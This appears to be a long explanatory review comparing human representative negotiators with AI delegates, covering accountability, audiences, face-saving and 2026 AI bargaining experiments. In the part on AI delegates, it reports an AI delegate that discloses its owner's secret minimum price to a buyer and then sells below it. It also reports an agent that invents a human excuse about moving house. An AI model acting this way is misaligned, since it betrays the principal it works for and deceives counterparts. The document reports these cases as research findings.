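# Human representative negotiators as a baseline for AI delegates

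## What changes when someone else negotiates for you

In a representative negotiation, at least one negotiator bargains for somebody else. Lawyers settle lawsuits for clients, estate agents sell other people's houses, union officials agree wages for members, and diplomats work out treaties for governments. The person or organisation being represented is the principal. The person who negotiates for them is the representative, or agent, and the negotiator on the other side is the counterpart. When the principal is a large group, such as a union's members or a country's voters, researchers call it a constituency.

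In *Negotiating on Behalf of Others*, Mnookin and Susskind (1999) argued that most people who negotiate do so for someone else. They therefore thought most negotiation theory was wrong to start from two principals who deal with each other directly. *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a review of experiments on representatives, traces the topic's popularity among experimenters back to the 1960s.

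The representative can now also be an AI delegate, an AI system that negotiates for a principal. Today an AI delegate usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text. Decades of findings about human representatives are a good baseline for how AI delegates will behave only where the same factors influence both.

### One house, two limits

Suppose a woman is selling her house and will take no less than $300,000. This is her reservation value, the worst price she would accept rather than walk away. A couple wants to buy the house and will pay at most $320,000. Any price between the two limits leaves both sides better off than no sale, and this $20,000 range is the bargaining zone. If the couple's limit were $290,000, there would be no zone, and the talks should end without agreement, which is called an impasse. But impasse also happens when a zone exists,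 because neither side knows the other's limit and each has a reason to pretend that its own is tighter than it is. If the seller insists on $325,000 for long enough, she will lose buyers who would have paid up to $320,000.

If price is the only issue, the bargaining is distributive, meaning the two sides divide a fixed amount and any extra dollar for her comes from them. At $308,000, she ends up $8,000 above her limit and they end up $12,000 below theirs. At $315,000, the split is $15,000 to $5,000. The joint outcome, the sum of what both sides obtain, is $20,000 either way.

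The two sides can also negotiate the moving date. The seller's new flat will not be ready for three months, and staying put until then would save her $6,000 in rent and storage. Waiting would cost the couple $1,000. A late date therefore raises the joint outcome to $25,000, and a slightly lower price can give the couple a share of the gain. Trading across issues so that both sides benefit is called integrative bargaining. This trade depends on somebody mentioning the new flat, and a negotiator focused on hiding the seller's reasons for selling may never do so.

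### An agent in the middle

The seller now hires an estate agent to negotiate. The house and the two limits stay the same, but much else changes.

The agent has interests of his own. He may want a quick commission, a name in the neighbourhood for high prices, or an easy relationship with the couple's agent, whom he will meet again next month. People disagree about how much harm this does. *When You Shouldn't Go It Alone*, advice from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports that some experts think an agent's personal interests can keep the two sides from finding common ground. It argues that well-chosen agents with detailed instructions can almost always help them find it. That is practitioners' judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends heavily on the agents being well chosen.

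He also knows only roughly what his principal wants. Suppose she told him "around three hundred", and he takes this to mean a true minimum somewhere between $290,000 and $315,000, with every figure equally likely. If he agrees to $302,500, there is an even chance that she will refuse the deal and embarrass him in front of both sides. The safe course is to hold out for $315,000. The range in which he will settle then runs from $315,000 to $320,000, a quarter of its former width, although nobody's real limit has changed. *Negotiating Through an Agent* (Lax and Sebenius, 1991) models the general case mathematically. The agent's minimum demand rises as he becomes less certain of what the principal will accept, and rises further if he dislikes risk. This can often make disagreement more likely.

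Lax and Sebenius were thinking especially of union contracts and treaties, where the principal votes on the deal after the representative has made it. This power to accept or reject a deal is called ratification, and it is one of several ways to limit an agent's authority. A seller might let her agent discuss any terms but not sign, or let him sign only above $310,000. The Program on Negotiation's *Business Negotiation Techniques and Dealmaking* recommends something close to the first arrangement, in which the agent has a broad range to explore but the principal makes the final commitment.

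An agent also has to explain the price to the seller, which she wouldn't have to do for anyone if she bargained for herself. He knows while he is negotiating that she will judge him on it, and researchers call this expectation "accountability". He is therefore speaking to both the seller and the couple, and a firm line that would please her may give them a reason to look at other houses.

### Why people use agents anyway

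O'Reilly's textbook passage *Principal-Agent Relationship* cites a 1988 article by Jeffrey Rubin and Frank Sander for the standard reasons to negotiate through an agent. The agent may know the subject, as a tax attorney does, may know the process of negotiating, as an estate agent does, or may have influence that the principal lacks, as a Washington lobbyist does. The Program on Negotiation gives the example of a Californian writer who has never dealt with a commercial publisher and would do well to find a literary agent in New York.

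Another reason to use an agent is that agents are less emotionally involved in the outcome, according to The Business Professor's *Principal Agent Relationships in Negotiation*. When two parties have fallen out, this can matter more than expertise. Warring armies, for example, can sometimes discuss a ceasefire only through people both sides trust. An agent's limited authority also has tactical benefits. The agent can suggest a figure that the principal is free to disown the next day. He can also answer a pressing offer with "I'll have to ask her", which gives the principal a night to think, whereas she would have to say yes or no if she were negotiating herself.

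Using an agent also has costs. With a 5 per cent commission, the couple must pay nearly $316,000 for the seller to clear her $300,000. Messages also pass through another person, so the remark about the new flat may never reach the people who could have used it, though it may reach them sooner if the two agents discuss the sale. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment on property sales in which using an agent raised both the selling price and the rate of impasse.

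### Three sources of an effect

A result like that one could have several explanations. The agent may have cost money, had something to prove, or thought that agents are supposed to ask for more. Each explanation has different consequences once a machine takes over the job.

A structural effect comes from information, authority, fees or approval rules, and it occurs whoever the agent is. If a seller would happily take $305,000 but tells her agent to refuse anything under $310,000, the agent will turn down an offer of $305,000. Her brother or a computer program would do the same if they followed the instruction.

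An own-stake effect exists because the agent has pay, a career, a reputation or social standing to gain or lose. For example, a union official facing re-election may reject a wage offer that most of her members would accept, because her rival could use the deal to campaign against her. She would not have that reason to reject the offer if there were no election.

A learned norm is a belief about how a representative ought to behave, picked up from other people or from training data. Suppose a man sells a bicycle as a favour for a neighbour who has moved abroad. He earns no commission, and the neighbour will never ask about the price. He still haggles harder than he would over his own bicycle, because he thinks people should do so when the money is someone else's.

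Real cases mix the three. A commission, for instance, is subtracted from the bargaining zone and also gives the agent a motive. Researchers can separate these two effects only by changing one while holding the other constant, which is worth checking for in any experiment on representatives.

A language model has no salary, rent or next client, so effects that depend only on such things should disappear with AI delegates, unless developers or principals put something in their place. Structural effects should carry over almost unchanged. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, treat the prompt (the model's written instructions) as the agent's mandate, and note that companies surround working systems with approval layers, escalation rules and human sign-off. A delegate under these controls is in much the same position as an estate agent who may negotiate but not sign.

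An AI delegate can get from its instructions some of the motives that a human agent has personally. A human agent's impatience comes partly from his own life, such as a wish to close before the holidays. Liang and Xu simulated supply-contract talks between pairs of models, and the prompt specified how costly delay was for each side. Among the factors the experiment varied, this cost accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. The principal is free to state a cost in the prompt that differs from what delay really costs her.

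It is hard to predict which norms an AI delegate will have learned. Developers train language models on text by people with careers and reputations, presumably including many hard-nosed lawyers and union negotiators. A model could reproduce their conduct without having their reasons for it. But it could also have learned to be deferential. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers, leaves models inclined to defer to whoever is speaking to them. This is mostly a virtue in an assistant, but in a negotiation the speaker is the counterpart. In their example, the owner of a used car tells her AI delegate to ask $15,000 and keep her $12,000 minimum secret. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the delegate tells him. One turn later it agrees to $11,500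 and adds that she seems "pretty motivated". Li and Shi go on to test models for this sort of disloyalty, but the example alone is reason to doubt that an AI delegate will err on the side of toughness, as the human stereotype would suggest.

### AI delegates in 2026

Businesses already use such systems to buy things. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart has deployed agents from the company Pactum across thousands of suppliers to negotiate small contracts ("tail spend"). Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. Alibaba's Accio supplies agents that negotiate prices with manufacturers, and FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. For consumers, Li and Shi list Pine AI, Li's employer, which disputes bills and cancels subscriptions by telephone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls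 small businesses to find out prices and availability. The Qwen app and Honor's assistant YOYO make restaurant bookings and appointments. Several of these services barely negotiate, and the lists show only that the products exist, not how well they bargain.

It is also unclear how much of a negotiation people want to hand over. In an experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three. They preferred an AI advisor, which left them more control, to a delegate that acted for them, but groups made the largest average gains when a delegate was available.

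Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), by Kevin Troy and three colleagues, tested full delegation. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a week-long classifieds market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. Their answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack, the company's chat system. Nobody could intervene, and the agents did not ask their principals for approval.

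The company ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Only one copy, which used Opus throughout, counted, and participants did not know which one until they had answered a survey. In that copy the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people exchanged the goods in person.

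The main result was that Opus agents did better than Haiku agents, completing about two more deals per person. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The average price differences may be somewhat overestimated, because deals weren't randomly assigned and Opus may also have been better at finding promising ones. Anthropic was more worried that participants seemed not to notice the difference. They rated Opus and Haiku deals as almost equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other ranked their Haiku results higher.

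A stronger model does not always win. When Liang and Xu set the top models of different companies against each other, Alibaba's highly capable Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gains as a seller. *Project Deal* also took place in a friendly setting, where volunteers from one office traded odds and ends with colleagues. It had no comparison group of people who haggled for themselves, so we cannot tell from it how delegation itself affected prices.

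Anthropic's experiment gives a first look at what can produce an effect when agents have no pay or career and their deals need no ratification. Imperfect knowledge of the principal clearly played a part, since one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Instructions about how to bargain had surprisingly little effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that gap came from the higher asking prices they had set, and buyers who asked for it paid no less than other buyers. With 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people prompted their agents did affect results.

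Training also affected the agents' behaviour. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for its slow reply, saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person on the internet, where much of its training text comes from.

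## Accountability to constituents and tougher bargaining

An estate agent who will have to explain the sale price to the seller usually bargains harder than one who won't. Psychologists, mostly American, have studied this pressure in the laboratory since about 1970. They usually find that accountable negotiators concede less, threaten more and have more trouble reaching agreement. The effect is moderate, though, and in some experiments it disappeared or reversed.

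### What the experimenters change

Studies hold representatives accountable in up to three ways. Representatives have to justify the deal to their constituents afterwards, the constituents evaluate their performance, and the constituents control part of their reward. Gelfand and Realo (1999), in *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, used all three. They put students in pairs, gave each pair ten minutes to get acquainted, and then told each student separately that he or she would negotiate the terms of an advertisement on behalf of the other, the "manager", so every student was in fact a representative. In the high-accountability condition, students expected to write a one-page essay justifying the agreement. They expected the manager to read it, write an evaluation, and decide how many of the lottery tickets earned in the deal they would get. In the low-accountability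 condition, the deal would be kept confidential, even from the manager, and the two would share the tickets equally.

Everyone in that design represents somebody, so the comparison isolates accountability. Many older experiments compared accountable representatives with people who bargained for themselves, which changes both whether negotiators represent someone and whether they are accountable. But because the essay, the evaluation and the tickets all come together, the design can't show which of them produced the effect. This matters more for AI delegates than for humans, because the tickets give the negotiator a personal stake, and an AI delegate could write the essay without having any use for the tickets.

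### The early experiments

Hall (2015) traces scholarly interest in accountability of any kind to early negotiation research, particularly experiments by Klimoski (1972) and Klimoski and Ash (1974). Gruder (1971), in *Relationships with opponent and partner in mixed-motive bargaining*, had already compared accountable bargainers with unaccountable ones. Benton (1972) made the same comparison with pairs of group representatives who had to divide a fixed amount. Gelfand and Realo report that Benton's accountable representatives negotiated for longer, made fewer concessions, rejected more offers and reached more unequal deals. They list all four experiments as distributive bargaining in which accountability made people more reluctant to concede.

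The same thing happened when negotiators could gain by trading across issues. In a 1981 experiment by Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, highly accountable negotiators made more threats, committed themselves to fixed positions more often and tried harder to dominate the other side. They got lower outcomes than negotiators with little accountability.

It isn't obvious why having to explain a deal should make anyone tougher, since a lost sale might annoy the seller as much as a low price would. Part of the reason is that the representatives Gruder studied thought their constituents cared much more about winning than the representatives themselves did. If representatives generally believe this, a group can end up with a negotiator who is tougher than any of its members wanted.

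Benton and Druckman (1974), in *Constituent's Bargaining Orientation and Intergroup Negotiations*, tested the role of such beliefs with 80 pairs of female undergraduates, who had to agree on how to allocate a reward. Some bargained only for themselves, and others also represented a constituent. Some representatives had instructions to cooperate, some had instructions to compete and some had none. Those without instructions behaved much like those told to compete: they had similarly competitive goals and turned down offers in much the same way. (Gelfand and Realo, who report this result, date it to 1973, but elsewhere they credit the design to the 1974 article, which fits better.)

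Much of the toughness therefore seems to come from representatives' guesses about what their constituents want. Representatives without instructions may also have held firm to avoid blame, since a negotiator can blame the other side for a failed negotiation but not for giving too much away. But that motive would have been just as strong for representatives whose constituents wanted cooperation, and they yielded more than those whose constituents wanted competition, so accountability does not make representatives tough when their constituents have asked for something else.

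Trying to please constituents can also lead representatives to serve them less well. Gelfand and Realo cite a 1978 experiment by Adelberg and Batson in which representatives had to allocate help. Accountable representatives more often chose a rule they thought their constituents would like over the rule that would have helped them most.

### How large the effect is

In the working paper *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, Druckman (1993) combined the results of more than 70 bargaining experiments published over 25 years. He compared how strongly eight features of the bargaining situation, such as time pressure and the distance between opening positions, affected "yielding", meaning concessions and other movement away from an opening position. For some features, he also had data on how long agreement took.

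The experiments reported their results in different statistics, so Druckman converted each one to a correlation, r. This is 0 when a feature makes no difference and 1 when it explains everything, and here a minus sign means that the result went against the hypothesis. For an experiment that compares two groups and reports an F ratio, the conversion is

r = √(F / (F + df))

F measures the difference between the groups relative to the variation within them, and df, the degrees of freedom, grows with the number of participants. In 1973, for example, Benton and Druckman compared bargainers who were accountable to a teammate with those who were not. They obtained an F of 4.90 with 44 degrees of freedom, so r = √(4.90 / 48.90) = .32. Druckman then averaged the correlations for each feature.

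Representing a group had a correlation of .24, the seventh largest of the eight. Only the importance of the issues had a weaker effect, at .13. The negotiators' general orientation (competitive or cooperative) and the way they had prepared (planning a strategy or only studying the issues) had the strongest effects, at .39 each. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is about 6 per cent for representation and 15 per cent for each of the two strongest factors. Representation had the weakest effect on the time to agreement, at .26, compared with .43 for time pressure.

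The working paper gives no separate average for accountability, because Druckman defined representation as speaking for a group to which one is accountable. Five of the experiments in that category varied accountability to a constituency or evaluation by one. Gruder's gave correlations of .24 and .34 on two measures, Benton's .26, Benton and Druckman's .32 and Klimoski's .16, for an average of about .26. The fifth experiment gave −.46, and including it lowers the average to about .11. Without that experiment, the figure for representation as a whole would rise from .24 to .30. Benton's result was not significant at the conventional 5 per cent level (F = 2.95 with 40 degrees of freedom). The journal version, which Druckman (1994) published under the same title, counts accountability and representation separately among nine features. Both had significantly weaker effects than the leading features,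 and strong pressure to be accountable did not make the effects larger.

Druckman disagreed with the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, who had concluded from experiments on rival groups that loyalty to the group explains why its representatives compete. He objected that in their studies, representing a group went together with other things that make people competitive, such as planning strategy with teammates beforehand or facing a contest that only one side could win. He also argued that if representation were the main cause, its average correlation would be among the largest, but it is among the smallest.

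The ranking is rough. Druckman took an unweighted average, so a study with 15 degrees of freedom and a correlation of .53 counted as much as Klimoski's, which had 184 and found .16. He acknowledged that the categories contain too few studies for a significance test to show whether their averages really differ. Experimenters also applied some features more forcefully than others. One study of time pressure gave people only 45 or 90 seconds to negotiate, whereas a laboratory "constituency" may consist of someone the representative met that afternoon. A union official who has known her members for twenty years could well feel more pressure from them than a representative in such an experiment feels.

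Some of the ranked features also overlap. The strongest result for orientation, a correlation of .66, came from a 1971 experiment by Organ in which constituents, placed above the representatives in a simulated organisation, told them just before the talks how to approach the bargaining. When Druckman sorted people by their own attitudes in 1967, the correlation was only .21. The effect of orientation, which ranks ahead of representation, therefore partly reflects the constituents' wishes. Blake and Mouton still seem to have been wrong about a single dominant cause, because the correlations for representation range from .53 to −.46.

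At the low end of that range is Druckman's 1967 experiment, in which people represented a simulated organisation but did not answer to any superior in it. The correlation was .05, close to zero. Hermann and Kogan compared delegates with the leaders above them in 1968 and found a correlation of .39. From contrasts like this, Druckman suggested that representatives hold out more when they answer to a superior, when teammates are present, and when there is no obvious compromise that would let them settle without seeming to give in.

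### When accountable negotiators cooperate

The −.46 comes from a 1984 experiment by Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, who called accountability to constituents a "two-edged sword". Their accountable participants bargained for a company and earned real money. The company's owner would assess their work in writing and divide the money between them and the company based on that assessment. Despite this heavy accountability, participants who expected to cooperate with their counterpart in the future yielded more than people who were not accountable.

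The usual explanation is the dual concern model, which Pruitt later set out with Rubin. Accountability makes a negotiator reluctant to sacrifice her own side's interests. If she also cares about the counterpart's interests, she can satisfy both concerns only by finding a deal that is good for both sides. If she doesn't, the same reluctance leads to threats and stubbornness. An estate agent who has promised the seller a high price, but also wants to stay on good terms with the couple's agent, has a reason to ask about the moving date. Druckman's measure of yielding can't fully distinguish an agent who makes such a trade from one who gives in, because both move away from their opening position.

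Gelfand and Realo suspected that the standard result was partly a product of American culture. They reasoned that accountability pushes people towards whatever their audience will approve of, and that people who value independence expect approval for competing. More collectivist people, who see themselves mainly as members of groups, should expect approval for harmony. Their first study, the one with the lottery tickets, had 102 students at an American university, 66 of them white and 36 Asian American. Each negotiated with someone of the same ethnic background and gender. The pairs had four terms of the advertisement to settle, and the best trade across them was worth 6,200 points to each side. The researchers measured collectivism with 16 attitude questions.

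Among accountable pairs, the more collectivist ones went into the negotiation more willing to concede, reported more cooperative behaviour and earned more points. The pattern reversed among unaccountable pairs, where the less collectivist ones cooperated more and earned more. The interaction between accountability and collectivism was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for each measure. Accountability appears to have made both kinds of people do what they thought others expected of them, and without it they seem to have felt free to do otherwise.

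The second study asked 109 students in the United States and Estonia to imagine being the gallery's buyer, either with full authority and no evaluation or with a manager whose evaluation would determine their salary. Again, collectivist students expected a more cooperative negotiation when they were accountable and a less cooperative one when they weren't. This is weaker evidence, since nobody negotiated. Estonians and Americans also did not differ in collectivism, so the study doesn't really compare the two countries. In both studies, the researchers measured collectivism but could not assign it, so some other trait that goes along with it might explain the results. The first study also had only 51 pairs, each made up of people from the same background, and Gelfand and Realo thought that accountable collectivists might compete against an outsider.

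Negotiating in a team can also weaken the pressure of accountability. *Groups and solos in context* (O'Connor, 1997) found that accountable people showed the usual competitive response when they negotiated alone, but not in teams, where members shared the responsibility and each felt little of it. The solo negotiators also felt at a disadvantage before the talks began, which may be part of why they bargained so defensively. But accountability can still affect how teams fare. In *Negotiation Teamwork*, teams of friends bargained against teams of strangers, and the strangers took a larger share of the joint profit when the teams were accountable to a supervisor rather than negotiating on their own behalf.

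*Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports an experiment in which the effect of time pressure also depended on whether negotiators had constituents to answer to. Time pressure made people who were bargaining only for themselves less competitive. A principal who hopes that a deadline will soften the other side's lawyer may therefore be relying on evidence about people without clients.

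### Judging the method instead of the result

Negotiators may expect to answer to their principal for the result they got, which researchers call outcome accountability, or for how they negotiated, which is called process accountability. De Dreu, Koole and Steinel reported in 2000 that process accountability helped negotiators reach more integrative agreements. The proposed reason is that people who must defend their reasoning examine the information more carefully, so they are less likely to assume that whatever is good for the counterpart must be bad for them, a common mistake known as the fixed-pie perception.

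Simões (2011), in *Outcome and process accountability in negotiation*, separated the two kinds with 88 professionals from service and industrial companies who negotiated regularly in their work. In 44 pairs, they had up to 20 minutes to settle five terms of employment between a new recruit and a company. Simões told some that experts would examine the quality of the agreement, some that experts would examine their procedures and decisions, some both and some neither. He also encouraged everyone to cooperate and said that they would work with their counterpart the next day. The average joint outcomes, in points, were:

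| | No process accountability | Process accountability |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome accountability | 916 | 1,150 |
| Outcome accountability | 968 | 1,326 |

Outcome accountability alone added 52 points, which was not significant. Process accountability alone added 234, and both together added 410. People who expected questions about their method also estimated their counterpart's preferences more accurately, scoring .64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .39 for the rest. This greater accuracy statistically accounted for their better deals. Outcome accountability had no effect on accuracy.

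Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's work suggested that outcome accountability would help more than it did in such a cooperative setting. Simões suggests that the results differed because of who judged the participants. His participants answered to unknown experts who had no control over their pay, whereas Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's answered to an owner who would divide the money. He adds that his participants may have taken the instruction to cooperate as a hint that the experts wanted an even split, but this is hard to check because his account of how evenly each group divided the gains is inconsistent. The result for process accountability is more convincing because he had found the same thing in earlier work and De Dreu's group had reported it before him.

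### Approval, belief, or both

The human evidence suggests that negotiators get tougher only when they want approval and believe toughness will earn it. The wish for approval doesn't by itself determine which way people shift, as Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) showed outside negotiation in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their views on four political controversies, including the death penalty and affirmative action. Participants expected to defend their views to a liberal, a conservative, a person of unknown opinions or nobody. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores were more liberal, people who expected a liberal averaged 5.49, those who expected a conservative 4.37 and those who expected nobody 4.80. People who didn't know their audience's opinions hardly shifted, but they thought about the issues in more complex ways,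 scoring 2.05 for complexity against 1.56 for those who expected nobody.

These results held only for people who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. Once people had taken a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, and they spent their effort defending what they had already said. Negotiators therefore have reason to be careful with opening demands that their constituents can hear.

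Representatives without instructions also don't know their audience's views, but they assume that constituents like tough negotiators rather than analyzing the issues with an open mind. In humans, that assumption doesn't seem to be enough on its own to produce tough bargaining either. Gelfand and Realo's less collectivist students presumably believed the same things about managers in both conditions, but they cooperated more when no manager would see the deal.

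These two causes lead to different predictions for an AI delegate. If a wish for approval is essential, then a delegate with nothing to gain from a good evaluation should not become tougher when its instructions mention an evaluation, unless training has left it with some equivalent of that wish. Even then, it may seek approval from the wrong person. Li and Shi's car-selling delegate tried to satisfy the buyer it was talking to, and accountability to an absent owner would have to outweigh that tendency.

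If believing that the principal wants toughness is enough to produce it, an AI delegate could bargain hard even when it expects no evaluation. A person has to care about the principal's approval before a guess about her wishes affects his behaviour, but a model trained to follow instructions may act on its guess directly. Its toughness would then depend on what its training text implies about principals, and might well differ between models. Telling the delegate that its work will be reviewed later would have little effect, but an instruction such as "I would rather have a fair deal than the last dollar" should make it much less tough.

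In a mixed case, a model may have learned from human writing that people who must report to a boss bargain hard, and it may reproduce that pattern whenever a prompt mentions the boss. It would then respond to accountability much as Benton's students did, even though it had nothing at stake. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by independently varying two sentences in the prompt, one about whether the principal will review the deal and one about what she wants, and by including delegates that get neither.

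Process accountability should be easier to replace. If it works by making people pay closer attention to the counterpart's priorities, instructing an AI delegate to record those priorities before each offer might have the same effect, even if nobody reads the notes.

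## Being watched, and saving face

A seller holds her agent accountable when she asks him to explain the price afterwards, and has him under surveillance when she sits beside him while he bargains. Accountability and surveillance often occur together, but either can occur alone. Journalists may watch a diplomat without having any say over his career, and a client may review a lawyer's settlement line by line without having heard any of the talks.

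Negotiators also care about face, which means not wanting to look weak or foolish before an audience. That audience can be someone other than the principal. An estate agent may hate backing down in front of the couple's agent even when the seller is on holiday and would welcome a quick sale.

### Negotiators with an audience

In an experiment by Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton (1979), some negotiators bargained while their constituents watched and others bargained in private. The observed negotiators made more threats, committed themselves to fixed positions more often and argued harder for their own side. Both their own outcomes and the joint outcomes were worse. Similarly, an estate agent who spends the whole meeting defending a price of $315,000 may never discuss the moving date.

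A 1981 experiment by Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, which showed that accountable negotiators made more threats, also varied whether the two negotiators could see each other. *From the Field to the Laboratory*, a 2020 review of Carnevale's research by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, reports that negotiators who could see each other used more pressure tactics and did more to raise their own status. They also cooperated less, even when their constituents did not hold them accountable. The review and Druckman both describe the watchers as constituents, but the negotiators in this experiment were watching each other, so it is weak evidence about surveillance by a principal. It suggests that the other negotiator counts as an audience, whom a negotiator can try to intimidate by staring as well as by speaking.

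Men and women may react differently to being watched. Putnam and colleagues report that in 1986 research by Carnevale and co-authors, men relied on contentious tactics when constituents were watching. Women were more contentious than men in private. This may be because negotiators try to match what they think an audience expects of someone like them, and not all of them think it expects toughness.

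### Paying to save face

Brown's 1968 experiment shows that people will give up money to repair their image. *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (Johnson, 1971) describes how a confederate of the experimenter exploited each participant according to a fixed plan. An audience told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others that they had looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate and retaliated more severely, although this meant giving up money they could have earned. Anger about the exploitation can't explain the difference, since the confederate had treated both groups alike.

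Brown's 1970 experiment was less like a negotiation. He asked participants to describe embarrassing feelings in front of an audience, and they lost money if they departed from his instructions. Druckman counts it among his bargaining experiments and describes it as comparing an audience that evaluated the participants with one that did not. Participants who faced evaluation yielded less. If both groups had an audience, the experiment is better evidence about the fear of making a bad impression than about the effect of being watched.

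Johnson tested how the desire to save face affects responses to threats. He seated 20 male students, one at a time, across a barrier from an opponent who was secretly Johnson's confederate. Each player represented a nation and moved chips towards one of several goals. The best goal was worth 3,000 points and the next best 1,000. Only the first player to reach a goal got its points, which determined the students' pay. After the student's first move towards the best goal, the confederate sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went there. The fine would have wiped out the prize, so a student who believed the threat would do better going for the 1,000-point goal.

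Either a man or an attractive woman called out the moves and plotted them on the wall. Johnson expected male students to worry more about their image in front of the woman. Of the ten students with the male observer, nine complied with the threat at once and one complied later. Of the ten with the female observer, two complied at once, four complied later and four never did. The students with the female observer also rated the opponent as more foolish but less greedy. Johnson's explanation was that people normally see a threat as an attempt to win more money, but someone worried about his image sees it as a personal attack. He advised people to deliver threats in private.

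The experiment was very small, and the woman's presence could have affected more than the students' concern for face. But neither Johnson's students nor Brown's humiliated participants had a real principal watching them, so people can feel pressure to look strong even without one.

Deutsch (1961) had already connected face with failed bargaining. In *The Face of Bargaining*, pairs played a bargaining game and had the most trouble agreeing when both players could threaten each other. They had somewhat less trouble when only one could, and they did best when neither could. Deutsch explained this partly by the players' need to maintain face, since someone who gives in to a threat looks weak.

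A third party can sometimes make it easier to concede, because a negotiator who accepts a mediator's figure can say that the mediator proposed it. Johnson cites his 1970 work with Pruitt, in which a strong need to save face made agreement less likely unless a third party intervened. However, Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, found that bargainers with a high need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention. Perhaps those who expected intervention saw no reason to make an embarrassing concession beforehand.

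### Why the average effect is small

Druckman's average correlation between visibility and yielding was only .28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation and ranked visibility sixth among his eight features. In his 1994 version, visibility was one of the two features with the weakest effects. These findings seem hard to reconcile with experiments in which an audience led people to threaten each other and give up money.

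Part of the answer is that the individual effects were not very large either. All five experiments in the average found that negotiators yielded less in front of an audience, with correlations between .18 and .39. The two that most plainly compared negotiators with and without constituents watching (Organ in 1971, and Pruitt, Carnevale and two colleagues in 1986) had correlations between .27 and .29. Leaving out the 1981 experiment, in which the visual contact was between negotiators, doesn't change the average.

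A statistically significant result can easily be this small. The 1981 experiment had 60 degrees of freedom, so a result was significant at the 5 per cent level if F was at least 4.00. Druckman's formula converts that value to a correlation of √(4.00 / 64.00), or .25. An article can therefore correctly report that surveillance made negotiators tougher even if surveillance explains only 6 or 7 per cent of the differences among them.

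The average also measures only how far people yielded. The harm in the 1979 experiment, which is not among the five, was broader. Threats and missed trades could lower the joint outcome even if negotiators conceded about as much as they would have in private.

The audiences differed as well. Druckman contrasts Brown's 1970 experiment, which had the largest effect, with one he ran with Rozelle in 1975, which had the smallest. Brown's participants risked both embarrassment and money. Druckman and Rozelle's participants had no money at stake and had to defend a position they did not believe in, so they may not have minded much if they looked weak defending it.

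Druckman suspected that laboratory audiences matter less than real ones. He ran a mock conference on industrial emissions, with scientists in one run and experienced diplomats in another. The participants judged the amount of media coverage particularly important to their decisions in the later stages, but gave little weight to being their delegation's main representative. These are self-reports, and in the final stage media coverage changed at the same time as the deadline and other conditions.

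### The case for closed doors

Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used game theory to compare bargaining in public with bargaining in private. The argument against openness is that constituents who can't tell a good deal from a bad one have to judge their representative by what they can easily see, such as tough demands. Representatives therefore have a reason to posture, taking harder positions than their constituents' interests justify, which makes the talks more likely to fail.

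In the house sale, for example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the couple's limit is $312,000 and a 40 per cent chance that it is $320,000, and he can make only one serious demand. If he asks for $312,000, the couple will certainly pay, and the seller will gain $12,000 over her minimum. If he insists on $320,000, she has a 40 per cent chance of gaining $20,000, which is worth $8,000 on average, so he would serve her better by asking for $312,000. But she doesn't know the odds, and she has heard that some agents go easy on buyers to please the agent on the other side. If she is watching, a demand for $320,000 convinces her that he isn't one of them.

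Now suppose each dollar she gains is worth 5 cents to the agent and her good opinion is worth $300. While she watches, the modest demand is worth $600 to him (5 per cent of $12,000). The bold demand is worth $400 plus the $300, or $700, so he insists on $320,000, and more often than not the sale falls through. Closed doors help because she then learns only the result and can't reward a demand that failed. He wins her good opinion only if the couple pays $320,000, so the bold demand is worth $400 plus 40 per cent of $300, or $520, and he asks for $312,000 instead.

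An agent may want to look skilled as well as loyal. *Open Covenants Privately Arrived At*, by Fingleton and Raith, models agents who differ in how well they can work out what the opponent wants. Principals don't know how skilled their own agents are, and agents care about their reputations, a motive economists call career concerns. In this model, when principals can see the whole negotiation, not just the outcome, less skilled agents bargain more aggressively. A skilled agent can make a high demand because he knows the other side will accept it. An agent who doesn't know may make the same demand because a cautious demand would reveal his ignorance.

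Visible toughness can also help the principal. A negotiation textbook from McGraw Hill advises negotiators who want to limit their concessions to act in view of their constituents, since the other party will then see that they can't easily change position. To encourage concessions on both sides, it recommends negotiating without an audience. Bargaining in public works only if the counterpart believes that backing down would hurt the negotiator. If both sides do it, both may be unable to concede.

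### What secrecy can hide

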